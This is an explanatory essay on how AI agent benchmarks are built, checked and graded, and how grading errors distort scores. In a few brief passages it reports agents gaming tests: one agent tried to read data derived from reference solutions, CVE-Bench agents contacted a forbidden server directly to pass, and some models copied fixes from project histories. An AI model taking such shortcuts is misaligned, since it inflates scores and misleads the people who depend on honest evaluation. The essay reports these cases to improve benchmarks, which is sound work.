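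The 8.1% effect may be smaller for later models, because the researchers chose factors that they expected to trouble the models they knew. A messy feature can even help a model. In one task, the agent had to find a fact in "the AR report" among a set of files. When the researchers scrambled the file names and dropped the report's name from the question, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed.

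METR moved to a larger set of tasks with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but its results page, last updated in May 2026, still cites the 2025 finding on messiness. *AM-Bench* (October 2026) is the nearest newer evidence, though it covers only unclear and missing information. Success fell from 76.5% to 33.7% or less in all six altered versions. Differences between tasks can't explain the drop, because *AM-Bench* compares versions of the same task.

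### The operational design domain

Engineers of automated cars have a standard way to state the scope of a claim. The standards body SAE International defines a driving system's operational design domain as the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. A manufacturer might specify motorways, in dry weather and daylight, at up to 60 km/h. A million kilometres of safe driving in those conditions is good evidence that the system is safe in them, but very weak evidence that it is safe in snow.

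Agent tests could come with a similar statement. The one for Epoch AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified would specify small, clearly described changes to a few well-known Python projects, made in the sealed container and within the token limit. METR already states one such limit, warning that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons (the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time) above 16 hours.

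Testers can also check how sharp the boundaries are. Rabanser and colleagues change something that shouldn't matter, such as the date format or the wording of a request, then divide the new success rate by the old one, capping the result at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% when the date format changes scores 0.75. They point out that a less capable system can still be highly reliable "within its envelope", which is all a buyer needs for many jobs.

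The comparison with cars does not hold when conditions change. An automated car that leaves its domain is supposed to hand control back to the driver or, in more advanced systems, stop safely. It can do this because rain and road types are fairly easy to detect. An agent would have to notice that its instructions were incomplete, which agents are not good at. When Huang and colleagues made information vague or removed it, agents in three of the four scaffolds asked for clarification in only about one run in ten, and agents in the fourth asked in about one in four.

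## How the tasks and their environments are built

Before anyone can test an agent on the airline refund, somebody has to decide which booking it concerns, how to read the policy and when the conversation ends. Building a benchmark means making decisions like these for dozens or hundreds of tasks. Builders usually work in roughly this order:

1. Name the ability they want to measure.
2. Find or write tasks that call for it.
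3. Fix the environment, down to the versions of the software.
4. Write the instructions for the agent.
5. Produce a reference solution.
6. Write the grader.
7. Run trial agents and read through what they did.
8. Have people review the tasks.
9. Freeze a version and publish it.
10. Maintain it.

Builders rarely finish a task in one pass, because a trial run often reveals a fault in the instructions or the grader that they need to repair.

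### One task for the command line

Terminal-Bench is a collection of tasks that an agent does by typing commands. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes building one in which the agent must install Windows XP on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The short instructions cover where to find the installation disc, what to name the administrator's account and how to make the screen visible from outside, but leave the installation method to the agent. The method is the hard part, because if even one setup question has no answer supplied, the installer opens a window and the attempt ends. The reference solution therefore rebuilds the disc with a file containing all the answers.

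The grader searches the virtual disk for the fingerprints of 12 Windows files and for a picture that exists only if the installer created the right account. It also takes a screenshot, which must be at least 85% similar to a reference image of the login screen. These checks don't depend on how the agent installed Windows. The task never entered the official collection because the installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes, which made the benchmark awkward to run.

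Bercovich (2026) complains in *Good Benchmarks* that most people write benchmark instructions as they would write a prompt, with hints and repetition to help the agent succeed, when the purpose is to find out whether it can. Some task writers instead delete words from working instructions until agents fail. Others demand such an elaborate output format that an agent fails for putting a dollar sign in front of a number. Bercovich suggests a rough test of whether instructions are complete. If two experts each wrote a grader from the instructions alone, any solution that passed one grader should also pass the other.

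A reference solution can hide the fact that a task's instructions are missing information. Suppose the task is to match invoices despite typing errors, and the author, who invented the errors, writes a solution that corrects exactly those. The solution passes, but an agent may reasonably choose another way to clean the data and fail. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which presents an automated auditor for benchmarks, attributes such gaps to authors who already know the solution and so leave assumptions out of the instructions. Bercovich wants the reference solution to investigate before fixing anything, using commands that would reveal the problem to an agent.

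### Tasks taken from past work

Open-source projects keep a public record of each problem, the change that solved it and the tests for that change. A program can collect thousands of these records, as one did for SWE-bench. But contributors wrote them for one another, and the pieces often don't form a coherent task for someone who didn't follow the discussion.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user noticed that a function ignored a setting called `copy`, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The developers decided to retire the setting with a warning, and settled the wording while discussing the change. The test requires that warning word for word. An agent given only the user's question would have to guess both that the project wanted a warning and exactly how it was worded.

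The issue report came before the discussion and the test reflected its outcome, so the two could differ without anyone having made a mistake. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that contributors write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject others that work equally well.

OpenAI set up the expert review behind SWE-bench Verified to remove such tasks. It recruited 93 Python developers, who first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that its own team had carefully labelled. Three developers separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the report was, and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings and removed every problem with a 2 or 3 on either scale, along with any that had other serious faults.

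This rule also removes good tasks. If each of the three reviewers independently rejected 10% of the good tasks by mistake, the rule would remove 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepted such losses to be more confident in the tasks that remained. The review removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks, leaving about 540. From these, OpenAI made a set of 500 by keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random.

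GPT-4o with its best scaffold solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the verified ones. Part of the rise may have come from the verified set having a larger share of short repairs. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as one would expect if many of the removed tasks had been impossible. Later audits found that the review had still missed many flaws.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects for *SWE-Bench Pro* and published 731 of them. They built each task from two consecutive saved versions of a project, using the changes to the test files for grading and the remaining changes as the reference solution. People then rewrote the task description and added a list of requirements, based partly on what the tests check, along with the names of any functions the tests call.

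With a list like that, the scikit-learn agent would have known which warning to give. But the agent also no longer has to work out what the project wants, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the ability to carry out a repair described in detail. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken even with these additions. It now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models.

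### A simulated shop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses two invented businesses, a shop and an airline, instead of old conversations. For each, the researchers designed a small database by hand, with tools to read and change it and a policy for the agent to follow. GPT-4 then wrote code to fill the databases. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Finally, the researchers wrote 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline.

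Each task is a private brief for a second language model, which plays the customer. In one, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and not very talkative. The agent has to learn what she wants by talking to her. It passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain both 54.04 and 41.64.

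The brief is so detailed because the grader accepts only one final database. If the brief gave Mei no preference about where her money should go, the simulated customer might name one card in one run and a different card in the next, and the grader would reject one of those runs. Yao and colleagues found and fixed such gaps by running a draft, reading the conversation and amending the brief. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked every task that the agent rarely or never completed. This took a lot of work up front, but a program could then grade any number of conversations by comparing two databases.

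### Features removed from working games

Specialists can also write tasks specifically to test agents. La, Jo and colleagues (2026) built *GameEngineBench* to test whether code written by agents still works when a whole game is running with several players connected. They took nine existing projects made with Unreal Engine, a widely used system for building games, and removed working features from the code. They then described how each feature should behave and wrote new tests for it with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Two experts with industry experience of the engine reviewed all 110 tasks.

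When a player is hurt, for example, the server has to lower that player's health, and the other players' machines have to receive the new value. Nobody can confirm this by reading the code or running a single machine, so the grader starts a full game, with connected players if the task needs them, and checks what happens. Of 493 submissions that passed all the simpler tests, 209 failed at least one test in the full game.

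Eleven combinations of model and scaffold each tried every task once, making 1,210 submissions. La and colleagues regraded all of them on fresh machines. Ten of the 11,307 individual test results changed, but every verdict stayed the same. This is a good result for a game engine, which never runs exactly the same way twice. Most of the tests allow for this variation by waiting, up to a time limit, for a condition to become true instead of checking it at a fixed moment.

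A grader can make the same mistake every time, so two experts checked 195 submissions against the task descriptions. They initially disagreed on 3 of the 30 submissions they both reviewed, but after discussion they upheld all of the grader's verdicts. The researchers also planted 567 faults in copies of the reference solutions, and the tests caught 550 (97%). The tests would probably catch a smaller share of unforeseen faults, because the researchers had used the same planted faults to find and repair weak tests.

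### What the tasks cost

Two further projects rely heavily on automation. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a program that collects and filters tasks from past work without manual checking. In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent invent tasks involving email, calendars and files, and a second agent check them. Tasks needed an average of 2.67 rounds of repair before the second agent accepted them, and people then reviewed their quality.

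| Source of tasks | Benchmark | Number of tasks | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past work, collected automatically | SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | No manual checking |
| Past work, filtered by people | SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Three reviews of each of 1,699 problems |
| Simulated business | τ-bench | 165 | Hand-written rules and tasks, over 40 trial runs per shop task |
| Invented by an AI agent | STAGE-Claw | 40 | $35–40 and 1–2 hours per accepted task |
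| Written by specialists | Terminal-Bench | Hundreds | Thousands of hours in total, well over 40 for some of the best tasks |

These figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. SWE-bench Verified needed about ten reviews for each task it kept, even though the problems, solutions and tests already existed, while SWE-rebench V2 needed none. Its size makes it attractive for training models, one of its intended uses, but in a test each broken task can add an error to the score. Bercovich thinks most benchmarks would be better with fewer tasks and more work on each.

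### Checks before release

A task's reference solution has to pass the task's grader. If it fails, the task may be impossible, the grader may be rejecting correct work, or the machine may be unsuitable. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own machines. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit that covers Terminal-Bench 2.0, found that the reference solution or the agents' attempts at some tasks hit memory or disk limits. A single pass can also be luck, so Deng and colleagues ran their reference tests several times and dropped the problems that did not pass consistently.

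An agent that does nothing has to fail the task's tests. La and colleagues ran their tests on each game with the feature still missing and confirmed that the missing feature caused the failure. A project that doesn't start would also fail, but that wouldn't show that the tests can detect the missing feature. Running an agent that does nothing on τ-bench before release would have exposed the airline tasks that it could pass.

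Each run has to start from a clean state. KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, left correct answers in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them. Liang and colleagues build each environment twice from a clean state and check that the files, calendars, reminders, notes and email match.

The agent also must not be able to access the answers. Bercovich warns that an agent can generally read anything the builders put in the container when they create it. Terminal-Bench therefore copies its tests into the container just before running them. La and colleagues grade in a separate container that the agent never enters. They searched the records of 1,202 runs and found no sign that an agent had accessed the tests or solutions. But they also found that a shared store of graphics data may have held material compiled from the reference solutions. One agent tried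 to read data of this kind, though its submission failed.

Running agents on the tasks can expose faults that all these checks miss. One sign of a fault is a suspiciously good result. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always succeeded at one type of attack in CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into websites. The agents were supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but they could contact it themselves. Success rates fell by 10% when the researchers prevented this.

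Failures need an explanation as well. Bercovich runs agents in batches of five, looks for what the failures have in common, and checks whether it matches what the task's author expected to be hard. GPT-5 once failed a task because it opened a text editor and got stuck in it. In *GameEngineBench*, 43 tasks were not solved by any agent. Reference solutions passed all 43, which shows that the tasks are possible but not that their descriptions are adequate. One of these tasks requires every player to see the same generated map, and in ten of the eleven submissions the server and a player ended up with different maps. The task was meant to be difficult in this way, so it is more likely to be hard than unfair.

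Trial runs can also bias a test toward the agents that took part. La and colleagues revised their tests after watching the same eleven combinations of model and scaffold that they later scored. They then froze the tests and had every agent start again, so no scored submission had influenced the grading. The tests may still suit these agents slightly better than later ones, because nobody had seen the later agents' correct but unusual solutions.

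Human reviewers need to know the subject. Terminal-Bench once assigned reviewers at random, which Bercovich considers a mistake because they could tidy a task without noticing that its underlying idea was bad. A reviewer should be able to solve the task and should have built one before. For the most carefully checked part of *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of recorded command-line work, four authors ran the reference solutions step by step and checked that the instructions covered everything the tests required.

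### Human baselines

The task author's solution shows that a task is possible for someone who knows the answer. A human baseline, the result of giving the task to people who don't know the answer, is better evidence that the instructions are sufficient. It also shows how difficult the task is and gives readers something to compare an agent's score with.

For many of the tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, professionals worked in the same environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and voices to deter cheating, and paid them bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. Of about 460 attempts, 286 were usable successes. METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. This excludes people who gave up, which probably makes some difficult tasks look shorter than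 they are.

People also fail some of these tasks, so 100% is often the wrong comparison for an agent's score. *WebForge* (2026) reports that people solved 92% of GAIA's questions but only 78.24% of the tasks in WebArena, a test on copies of websites. An agent that scored 80% on WebArena would be slightly ahead of those people, although some of their failures may come from broken tasks rather than human mistakes.

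A comparison between people and AI agents depends on who took part and under what conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, recommends stating the number of people, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and any important differences from the AI's test. In La and colleagues' test, for instance, agents could compile their code but were told not to run the game. A programmer who could play the game and see what went wrong would have a much easier test.

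### When a tool reports something that never happened

A simulated environment can pass all the checks above and still mislead the agent. MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated system of patient records. When an agent sends a request to add something to a record, the system checks the format and returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but it doesn't change the record.

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, traced this through the benchmark's code. The benchmark's builders chose this simplification and documented it in their paper, but the agent has no way of knowing about it. The grader checks the success message and the contents of the request. It does not read the record back to confirm the change in any of the 150 tasks that call for an action. The score therefore measures whether an agent sent the right request. A hospital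 would also want to know that the prescription had reached the record, but an agent that checked the record afterwards would not find it.

Every simulation leaves things out. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider a simplification harmless if the agent is told about it. For instance, τ-bench's shop allows a customer to change an order only once. Few real shops are so strict, but the agent is told the rule and can plan around it. A comment in the program's code doesn't count as telling the agent, since the agent never sees it.

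They checked 34 tools that change data in four benchmarks and confirmed that seven were faulty. They also confirmed the problem with MedAgentBench's grader. In AgentDojo, a security test, they eventually checked all 25 data-changing tools and found that at least five did not behave as described. One cancels a calendar event and should remove it from the calendar, but the event still turns up in searches.

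Some faults in an environment can reverse the grader's verdict. In tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench, one tool adds data to a customer's phone line. It is supposed to check that the line is active, but that check had been disabled. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs that suspend a line, add data and then reactivate it. The grader passed every run with the faulty tool and failed every run with the repaired one. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the fault, so these runs show that it can reverse a verdict but not how often it does. The researchers don't claim that the fault made any published score wrong.

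Simulated customers don't behave quite like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench's 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong, which can change how often an agent succeeds. Among the shop tasks, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on the hard ones and better on the moderately difficult ones, so lowering every score by a fixed amount would not correct the error.

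### Keeping a benchmark working

A benchmark that relies on live websites starts to go out of date as soon as it is published. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in the original OSWorld and lowered one agent's score on them by 28 percentage points. In *WebFovea* (2026), the reference answers to 13 of 100 public tasks no longer matched the live site or used a different definition. The paper proposes storing a dated screenshot with each answer so that anyone can check whether the answer was ever right.

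Failing to maintain a benchmark also makes its scores incomparable. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that WebVoyager's creators did not keep its web tasks up to date, so later testers made their own fixes. One group dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Another changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. Two agents with the same WebVoyager score may therefore have been tested on different tasks.

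Checking hundreds of tasks by hand takes a lot of work. *PersonaTrail* (2026) first replays recorded visits to each website, which needs no language model. If fewer than three replays reach the right page, it gives a model the answer and tests whether the model can still complete the task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) chose tasks for its benchmark, KNOWS, that depend less on any one website, and it promises regular manual checks of the 23 web addresses and 20 tasks most at risk. It logs each change as a new version and archives the old ones so that earlier scores can still be interpreted.

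Software changes can also break a task. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* mentions tests that could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. Pinning every software version in a container prevents most of these failures, but it can't prevent changes to an outside service that the task depends on. Repairing a task can also make it easier or harder. The policy in *Benchmarks as Software* is to record the change in difficulty rather than adjust the task to restore the old pass rate.

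Some builders keep part of the test private. Deng and colleagues hold back 858 tasks from a separate set of projects so they can later check whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones, possibly because of contamination. They also have 276 commercial tasks, drawn from companies' private code, and publish only the results for these. In 2025 GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones. That gap is weak evidence of contamination, because the commercial code may be harder. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to audit, and OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks covers only the 731 public ones.

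Even a well-maintained benchmark eventually becomes too easy. Bercovich reports that many tasks which seemed reasonable for Terminal-Bench 2 would now be too easy, and the rules for version 3 exclude anything an average undergraduate could solve in a few days. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after auditing the tasks.

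## How graders decide, and how often they are wrong

In most of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI judged broken, the tests did not match the description, so an agent could do everything asked and still fail, or do only part of it and pass. Such mismatches are common. Zhu and colleagues turned the known pitfalls of agent tests into a list of questions for builders, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity, so at least four had both. A benchmark's flaws depend a good deal on how its grader works.

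### Text matching

The simplest grader compares the agent's answer with a stored answer, character by character. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects correct ones that are written differently, such as "240 dollars" when the stored answer is "$240". *ProbeAgent* (2026), which uses automatically graded environments to diagnose why agents fail, reports a hand check of 20 of them. One had a wrong stored answer, and five others had an unclear output format. Some graders compared the output byte by byte, so a correct answer would fail if its fields were in a different order or a space was missing, even though the instructions didn't specify field order or spacing.

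Builders can prevent this by specifying the format in the instructions. It is then fair to fail an agent that ignores them, although the score now partly measures how well the agent follows formatting rules.

A more lenient grader only checks whether the stored answer appears somewhere in the reply. This allows extra words, but it also accepts "The refund is not $240" when the stored answer is "$240". Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that printed the airline's entire database would pass 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks this way, because the output would contain the stored answers.

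Some graders search an agent's code for text patterns instead of running it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, audited the graders of six benchmarks while developing a system that writes graders automatically. One grader, in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, was supposed to check an analysis of survival times. It only searched the agent's program for five text patterns, and a single line that never runs could match all five. It passed a solution that used random numbers in place of the survival times.

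### Tests that run the agent's code

Unit tests, such as those for Django's login function, check the agent's code on inputs that a person chose, and they can be too strict or too weak. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study that added tests to SWE-bench Verified and found that wrong repairs had passed the original tests on 5.2% of tasks. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

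Even carefully written tests can accept incomplete solutions. The unit tests in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, were the strongest official graders that Zhang and colleagues examined, because the benchmark's builders wrote them by hand to accept any working implementation. The researchers created incomplete solutions by removing one block of changes at a time from each reference solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions got full marks.

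Randomised tests, also called fuzz tests, generate inputs automatically. The grader runs both the agent's code and a reference program on these inputs and compares the outputs. It can try far more cases than a person would write down, but only the kinds of case that the generator produces. For example, an agent might be asked to implement ReLU, a neural network function that returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If every random input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

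KernelBench varied the numbers in its random inputs, but not the shapes of the arrays or their arrangement in memory. Code that worked for only one arrangement could therefore pass, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

### Comparing final states

For a task such as changing a booking, the grader can compare the final state of the database with the expected one. The main advantage of this method is that the grade does not depend on the agent's claims, since an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without having done so. MedAgentBench's grader, which Bellibatlu and colleagues examined, loses this advantage because it relies on a success message. Errors occur when the grader checks too little of the state or the wrong part of it.

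CVE-Bench, for instance, includes an attack in which the agent tests a guess about a database's contents by telling the database to pause if the guess is right. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP. But the command can appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in its request. Zhu and colleagues fixed this fault and stopped agents from contacting the forbidden server directly. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

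OSWorld had the opposite error. Its Chrome graders checked for particular elements of a web page, so they rejected correct work after the websites changed their layout.

When the correct outcome is no change, a grader that compares states can't distinguish a careful refusal from doing nothing. This fault let an agent that gave empty replies pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. It persists in τ-bench's successor, tau2-bench, where Zhang and colleagues found 23 airline tasks on which doing nothing earns full marks.

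A correct final state can also hide a rule that the agent broke along the way. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of tau2-bench's airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data violated the airline's policy even though the final database was right.

### A language model as judge

Many everyday tasks have no single correct text or state to compare with. *ShellBench* (2026) has 100 such tasks, and a language model grades 90 of them because they ask for things like a note or a reply. The model decides whether each of several short statements about the result is true, rather than giving an overall verdict straight away.

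To check the judge, annotators graded 290 of these statements without seeing its verdicts and reached a consensus on 278. The judge agreed with that consensus 89.9% of the time. It passed 12 of the 76 statements the annotators failed, and failed 16 of the 202 they passed. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports 96% agreement for a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, on one agent's runs of 50 tasks.

These figures are for single decisions, and errors compound when a task depends on many of them. If a judge accepts 98% of true statements and a task requires ten statements to be true, a correct result has an 82% chance of passing (0.98¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

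Language models are also poor at applying rules that a program would apply perfectly. Zhang and colleagues audited 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, in which one model judges all the answers. When they gave it identical answers twice, at the setting that should minimise randomness, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, which one line of code could check correctly, but it failed numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed numbers that were 6% off on 40.

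### What grading errors do to a score

The effect of grading errors on a score follows from three quantities. Let p be the agent's true success rate, s the share of correct outcomes that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong outcomes that it accepts. A recorded pass is either a correct outcome that the grader accepted, which happens in a share ps of runs, or a wrong outcome that it accepted, which happens in a share (1 − p)f. The recorded rate q is therefore

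q = ps + (1 − p)f

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a grader accepts a fraction s = 90% of correct outcomes and f = 10% of wrong ones. An agent with a true success rate of 60% then scores 0.54 + 0.04 = 58%, which is 2 points too low. An agent with a true rate of 95% scores 0.855 + 0.005 = 86%, which is 9 points too low. The measured gap between them is 28 points instead of 35, because grading errors multiply every difference between agents by s − f, here 0.8. Scores range from 10% for an agent that never succeeds to 90% for one that always does.

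The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and f. If someone wrongly estimated that this grader accepts only 85% of correct outcomes, they would calculate the second agent's true rate as 0.76 / 0.75, or about 101%. That result is impossible, so it reveals that an estimate is wrong, but most wrong estimates produce a plausible number.

The formula also shows why a strong agent's recorded fails deserve suspicion. With a grader that is equally accurate for both agents, about 14% of the weaker agent's recorded fails are really correct outcomes (6 points out of 42), compared with 68% of the stronger agent's (9.5 points out of 14). The stronger agent makes so few mistakes that most of its recorded fails are grading errors.

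### When errors change the order of agents

If a grader accepts the same share of correct outcomes from every agent, and the same smaller share of wrong ones, its errors narrow the gaps between scores but don't change their order, except by chance, which matters more when the gaps are small. The order can change when these shares differ between agents. Suppose agent A succeeds on 80% of tasks but often in unusual ways, so the grader accepts only 85% of its correct outcomes. Agent B succeeds on 75%, in conventional ways, and the grader accepts 95% of its correct outcomes. If the grader also accepts 10% of wrong outcomes from both, A scores 70% and B about 74%.

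Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for this effect on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They had two language models read each task's description and tests and decide whether some reasonable, correct repair would fail the tests. Both models flagged the same 117 tasks, 23% of the benchmark. They also both flagged 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

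In one of the flagged tasks, a user reported that Django's date selector crashed when a request contained a very large year. The test requires the repaired function to return exactly "0-0-0". A repair that returned the submitted values, as the selector already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the strict requirements, and reran 2,186 failed repairs from the top 30 submissions, of which 61% now passed. Counting these as successes would change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, by up to ten places. This is an upper limit on the effect, because loosening a test also lets wrong repairs pass. When the researchers loosened tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed repairs passed.

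An opposite experiment, SWE-ABS, made the tests stricter. The new tests rejected about 20% of the repairs that had passed before, and all 30 submissions changed rank. Neither experiment gives the correct ranking, because each addresses only one kind of error.

### A consistent judge that misses most failures

Im compared several graders on the same 2,160 conversations between agents and simulated customers in tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks. One was the benchmark's own grader, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones. Another was GPT-4.1-mini, a language model that read the transcript without seeing the correct outcome or the company's policy, as a judge of a real customer-service agent might have to.

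When the judge graded the same conversation twice, its verdicts agreed 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of conversations. Both results arose because the judge passed about 96% of conversations. The benchmark's grader passed 53.4%, so a judge that passed every conversation would agree with the grader 53.4% of the time and with itself every time.

To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. Weighted to represent the full set, 56.8% of customers' requests had a correct outcome. Im reports each grader's errors as shares of all conversations, so dividing them by the shares of correct and wrong outcomes gives rough values of s and f:

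| Grader | Correct outcomes accepted (s) | Wrong outcomes accepted (f) | Score gain if true success rises 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own grader | 80% | 16% | 6.4 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 97% | 92% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 77% | 30% | 4.6 points |
| Write check | 97% | 50% | 4.7 points |

With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, an agent could improve a great deal while its score barely changed. The write check is a rule that uses no language model and tests only whether the task called for a database change and whether one happened. It doesn't distinguish correct changes from wrong ones, but it did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini.

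The labelled set included 11 conversations in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, presumably because the conversations ended politely. Giving it the policy didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of them without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct.

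The hand labels are uncertain too. The two annotators worked for the same organisation and had to meet to settle their disagreements about 62 of the 120 conversations. They found it hardest to agree on whether the agent had followed the policy (kappa was 0.31 even after they had clarified the criterion), so Im draws no conclusion about which grader judges that best. The results also don't rule out good model judges. The model judges in *ShellBench* and *SkillForgeBench* had specific criteria to apply, whereas Im's had to decide from a transcript whether the whole conversation had gone well.

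### The tests behind two coding benchmarks

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of those tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

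In 49 of these tasks, the tests enforced details of how the original programmer had written the repair. One such task, pylint-4551, comes from a request for a diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints, the notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The original repair added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The request never mentions that name, so an agent that solved the problem without a function of that name would fail with an import error before the tests had checked anything.

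In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, the description of sympy-18199 covers only one bug, in which a mathematical function overlooks zero as a solution. The original change also fixed two other reported problems with the same function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

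The 16% figure is a minimum, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks. Starting from failures works well for finding tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too weak. If a test accepts wrong repairs, models will appear to solve the task, so the task will never reach the reviewers.

The audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026 used both successful and failed attempts. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

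If the tasks OpenAI judged broken had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%. But the best model scored 80.3%, so at least ten points of its score came from those tasks, and it passed at least a third of them. That minimum is 7.7 points using the lower estimate of how many tasks were broken, and 14.4 using the higher one.

Weak tests explain part of this, since an incomplete repair can pass them. But the AI agents that investigated the benchmark put only 4.1% of its tasks in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, between 3.6 and 5 points of its score would still have to come from tasks with other faults, mostly tests that required something the description left out.

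A model can pass such a test by making the same choice as the original programmer, either because the surrounding code suggests it or because most programmers would make it. Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest. A model may also have seen the original repair in its training data or looked it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

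Nobody can therefore tell from the score alone how good the model is at the sound tasks. It could have passed every broken task and 72% of the sound ones (50.3 of 70 points), or all the sound tasks and only ten points' worth of broken ones. Publishing results for each task would settle this if people agreed on which tasks were broken.

### Wrong fails on websites and desktops

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 published runs that five benchmarks had recorded as fails. The runs came from computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs much as a person does. Two language models reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 of the others.

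Reviewers checked 150 failed runs and concluded that 23 of the fails (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of those, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it, and in the other seven the task itself was broken. Another five runs were unclear, and the remaining 122 were real failures. Because the sample is small, the true share of wrong fails could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%.

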